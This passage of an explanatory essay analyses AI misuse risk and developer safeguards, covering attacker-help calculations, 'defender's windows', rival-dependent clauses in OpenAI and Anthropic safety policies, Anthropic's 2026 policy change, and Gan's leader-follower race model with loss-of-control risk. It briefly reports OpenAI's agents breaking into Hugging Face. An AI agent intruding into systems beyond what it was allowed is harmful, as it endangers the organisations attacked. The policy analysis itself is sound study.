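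This calculation assumes that attackers know every model, can use any of them and always choose the best. It reduces a safeguard to one number, although a filter may stop beginners but not experts. It also ignores that some attacks require a minimum capability. If an attack needs at least 0.8, a follower at 0.7 is no use for it. The calculation can also understate the risk, because an attacker can combine models, giving the pioneer's model the steps that look harmless and the follower's model the rest.

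### What a pioneer's safeguard still achieves

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities. In the example, this is true of the 0.7 of help that the unprotected model already provides. But if the pioneer removed its safeguards, the help available would rise to 1, and the added 0.3 may include the most dangerous abilities. In the tests of Kimi K3, for instance, only the US models produced the most severe kind of exploit.

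The follower will eventually reach a capability of 1, but by then the pioneer will probably have advanced further. If the lag stays at six months and the pioneer's safeguards hold, attackers can use only the capabilities the pioneer had six months earlier. The safeguards therefore delay each increase in danger but don't prevent it.

Defenders can use the delay before open models catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than its earlier models, only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. If open models trail by six to seven months in hacking, those organizations had until about October or November to do this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging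 Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also said developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

After someone finds a flaw, a maintainer still has to write a fix and users have to install it. OpenAI acknowledges that weak access controls and underfunded maintenance have been cybersecurity problems for decades, and a few months of better tools won't solve them. Restricted access also helps the chosen organizations first, and many small companies may get no head start.

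The delay helps less in biology, because nobody can patch the human body's vulnerabilities as they would software. Governments can still use the time to prepare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes plans to identify the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early.

Many attackers don't look for the best tool. A teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate, or a small-time fraudster, may try the app already on their phone and give up if it refuses. Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because others lack the hardware and expertise to run or retrain these models. But altered copies can still spread beyond that group.

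Suppose 60% of attackers use only the pioneer's model and the other 40% choose the most useful one. The average help they get is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.31

Without the pioneer's safeguards, the help attackers get would be 1, because both groups would use the pioneer's model at full strength. The safeguards therefore prevent more than two-thirds of the help even though an unprotected alternative exists. The 60% is invented, and the real share surely differs by type of attack; it should be high for casual abuse and low for a government's hackers.

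Finally, open models also help defenders, as in Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, so the help available to attackers doesn't by itself determine how much damage they do. Open models also give academics who study attacks another option. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that these academics have much more trouble getting the special access that some companies give to researchers who study defense.

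### Clauses that depend on rivals

Pioneers could also use the second formula to argue for weaker safeguards. In the example, the pioneer could weaken its safeguards from 0.95 to 0.3 without raising the help available above 0.7, so an attacker who always picks the best model would be no better off. But if 60% of attackers use only the pioneer's model and the rest pick the best one, the average help across all attackers would rise from 0.31 to 0.7.

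Several companies have written versions of this argument into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the second version was broader and let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to admit the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

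In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would make the adjustment only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

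OpenAI's conditions don't allow a company to drop its filters just because a rival is careless. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. It would also have to estimate how many attackers rely on its model alone, which nobody knows well. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead the others to weaken their safeguards in turn, each by an amount that looked harmless.

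Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, while their own previous choice made little clear difference. Companies, unlike the participants, have lawyers, staff and a reputation to consider, so the game is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

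### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause training or delay a release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its filters against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against theft by hostile governments is now one of its recommendations for the industry.

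The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also found its old thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open. Because the risk was unclear, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Some of the strictest security measures were also more than one company could achieve alone.

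Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, is that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They first criticized the change but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new risk reports that Anthropic offers in exchange. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which a company admits high risk and then justifies the release is much easier to ignore.

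Other critics focus on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's employees had defended the old policy as a real commitment to pause. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, agreed with abandoning the old policy because he thought it unworkable, but said people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be by 2026.

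Mowshowitz also points out that the old exception applied when a rival had reached a danger threshold first or was about to. Under the new policy, Anthropic may cross the threshold first. This is the most serious objection, because a pioneer in the lead can't argue that attackers already have an equally good alternative. In the example, the pioneer can't use the follower's 0.7 to justify what it adds between 0.7 and 1.

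The current policy partly answers this objection with commitments that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. If Anthropic has a model that can automate most top-level research and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protection. Even as a pioneer, it will also try to act as a fast follower on safety by adopting a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

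The first promise will rarely apply if followers stay close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the same essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

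The six-week delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would no longer accept any restraint that puts it at a disadvantage. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, though the company may recover some of that time later. But Anthropic chose the delay itself and can decide differently next time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Such standards could reduce the pressure if developers whose safeguards now lag adopted them too.

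### A model of a leader and a follower

A pioneer can slow down and do more safety research, but this may achieve little if a follower keeps going. Gan (2026) studies this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a mathematical model of two countries' AI programs. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would finish the race in 18 months and, if it were alone, would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as measurements.

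The follower starts six months behind and advances at the speed

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader. With δ at 10.6% a month, it initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. The term shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

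Safety research lowers the danger of every later model. Accumulating an amount S of safety knowledge multiplies a developer's risk at any moment by e^(−S). A year of ordinary safety work cuts the leader's risk to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. The follower learns half as fast, so a year of work cuts its risk only to about 60%.

The table shows the chance of a catastrophe if both programs run to the end. In the last row, the leader spends 7.7% of its computing power on making models more capable and 25% on safety, instead of the usual 50% and 5%.

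| Leader's policy | Follower learns half as fast about safety | Follower learns as fast as the leader | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research continuing | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Slower throughout, with more safety research | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In this model, the risk falls only from 99% to 90% if the leader slows down, but to 35% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Sharing safety work does little if the leader races, because neither side has much time to learn before its AI models become dangerous.

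The outcome depends heavily on whether the leader's finished AI could somehow end the danger from the follower. If it could, a 12-month pause by the leader would cut the total risk from 80% to 29%. A monthly limit on the leader's risk would raise the total from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up to a very powerful model. Gan's results therefore support Anthropic's concern about some kinds of unilateral restraint, but not the view that a leader gains nothing by pausing.

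The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages, which rest on assumed inputs. Gan also assumes that the follower adopts the leader's safety knowledge, without explaining why it would. The catastrophes in the model come from severe failures or loss of control over AI, so the risks from the two programs add up. The leader's safety work therefore always removes some risk, which it doesn't always do when an attacker can choose the most useful model, but it can't remove the risk the follower creates.

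An agreement could give the follower a reason to adopt the safety work. Gan considers a pause in which both countries stop increasing capability and check each other's compliance. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted would catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. In Gan's main example, both countries would find the agreement worth its monitoring costs for 18.9 months. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend that to 25.5 months, because a safer pause gives both countries more to lose by cheating.
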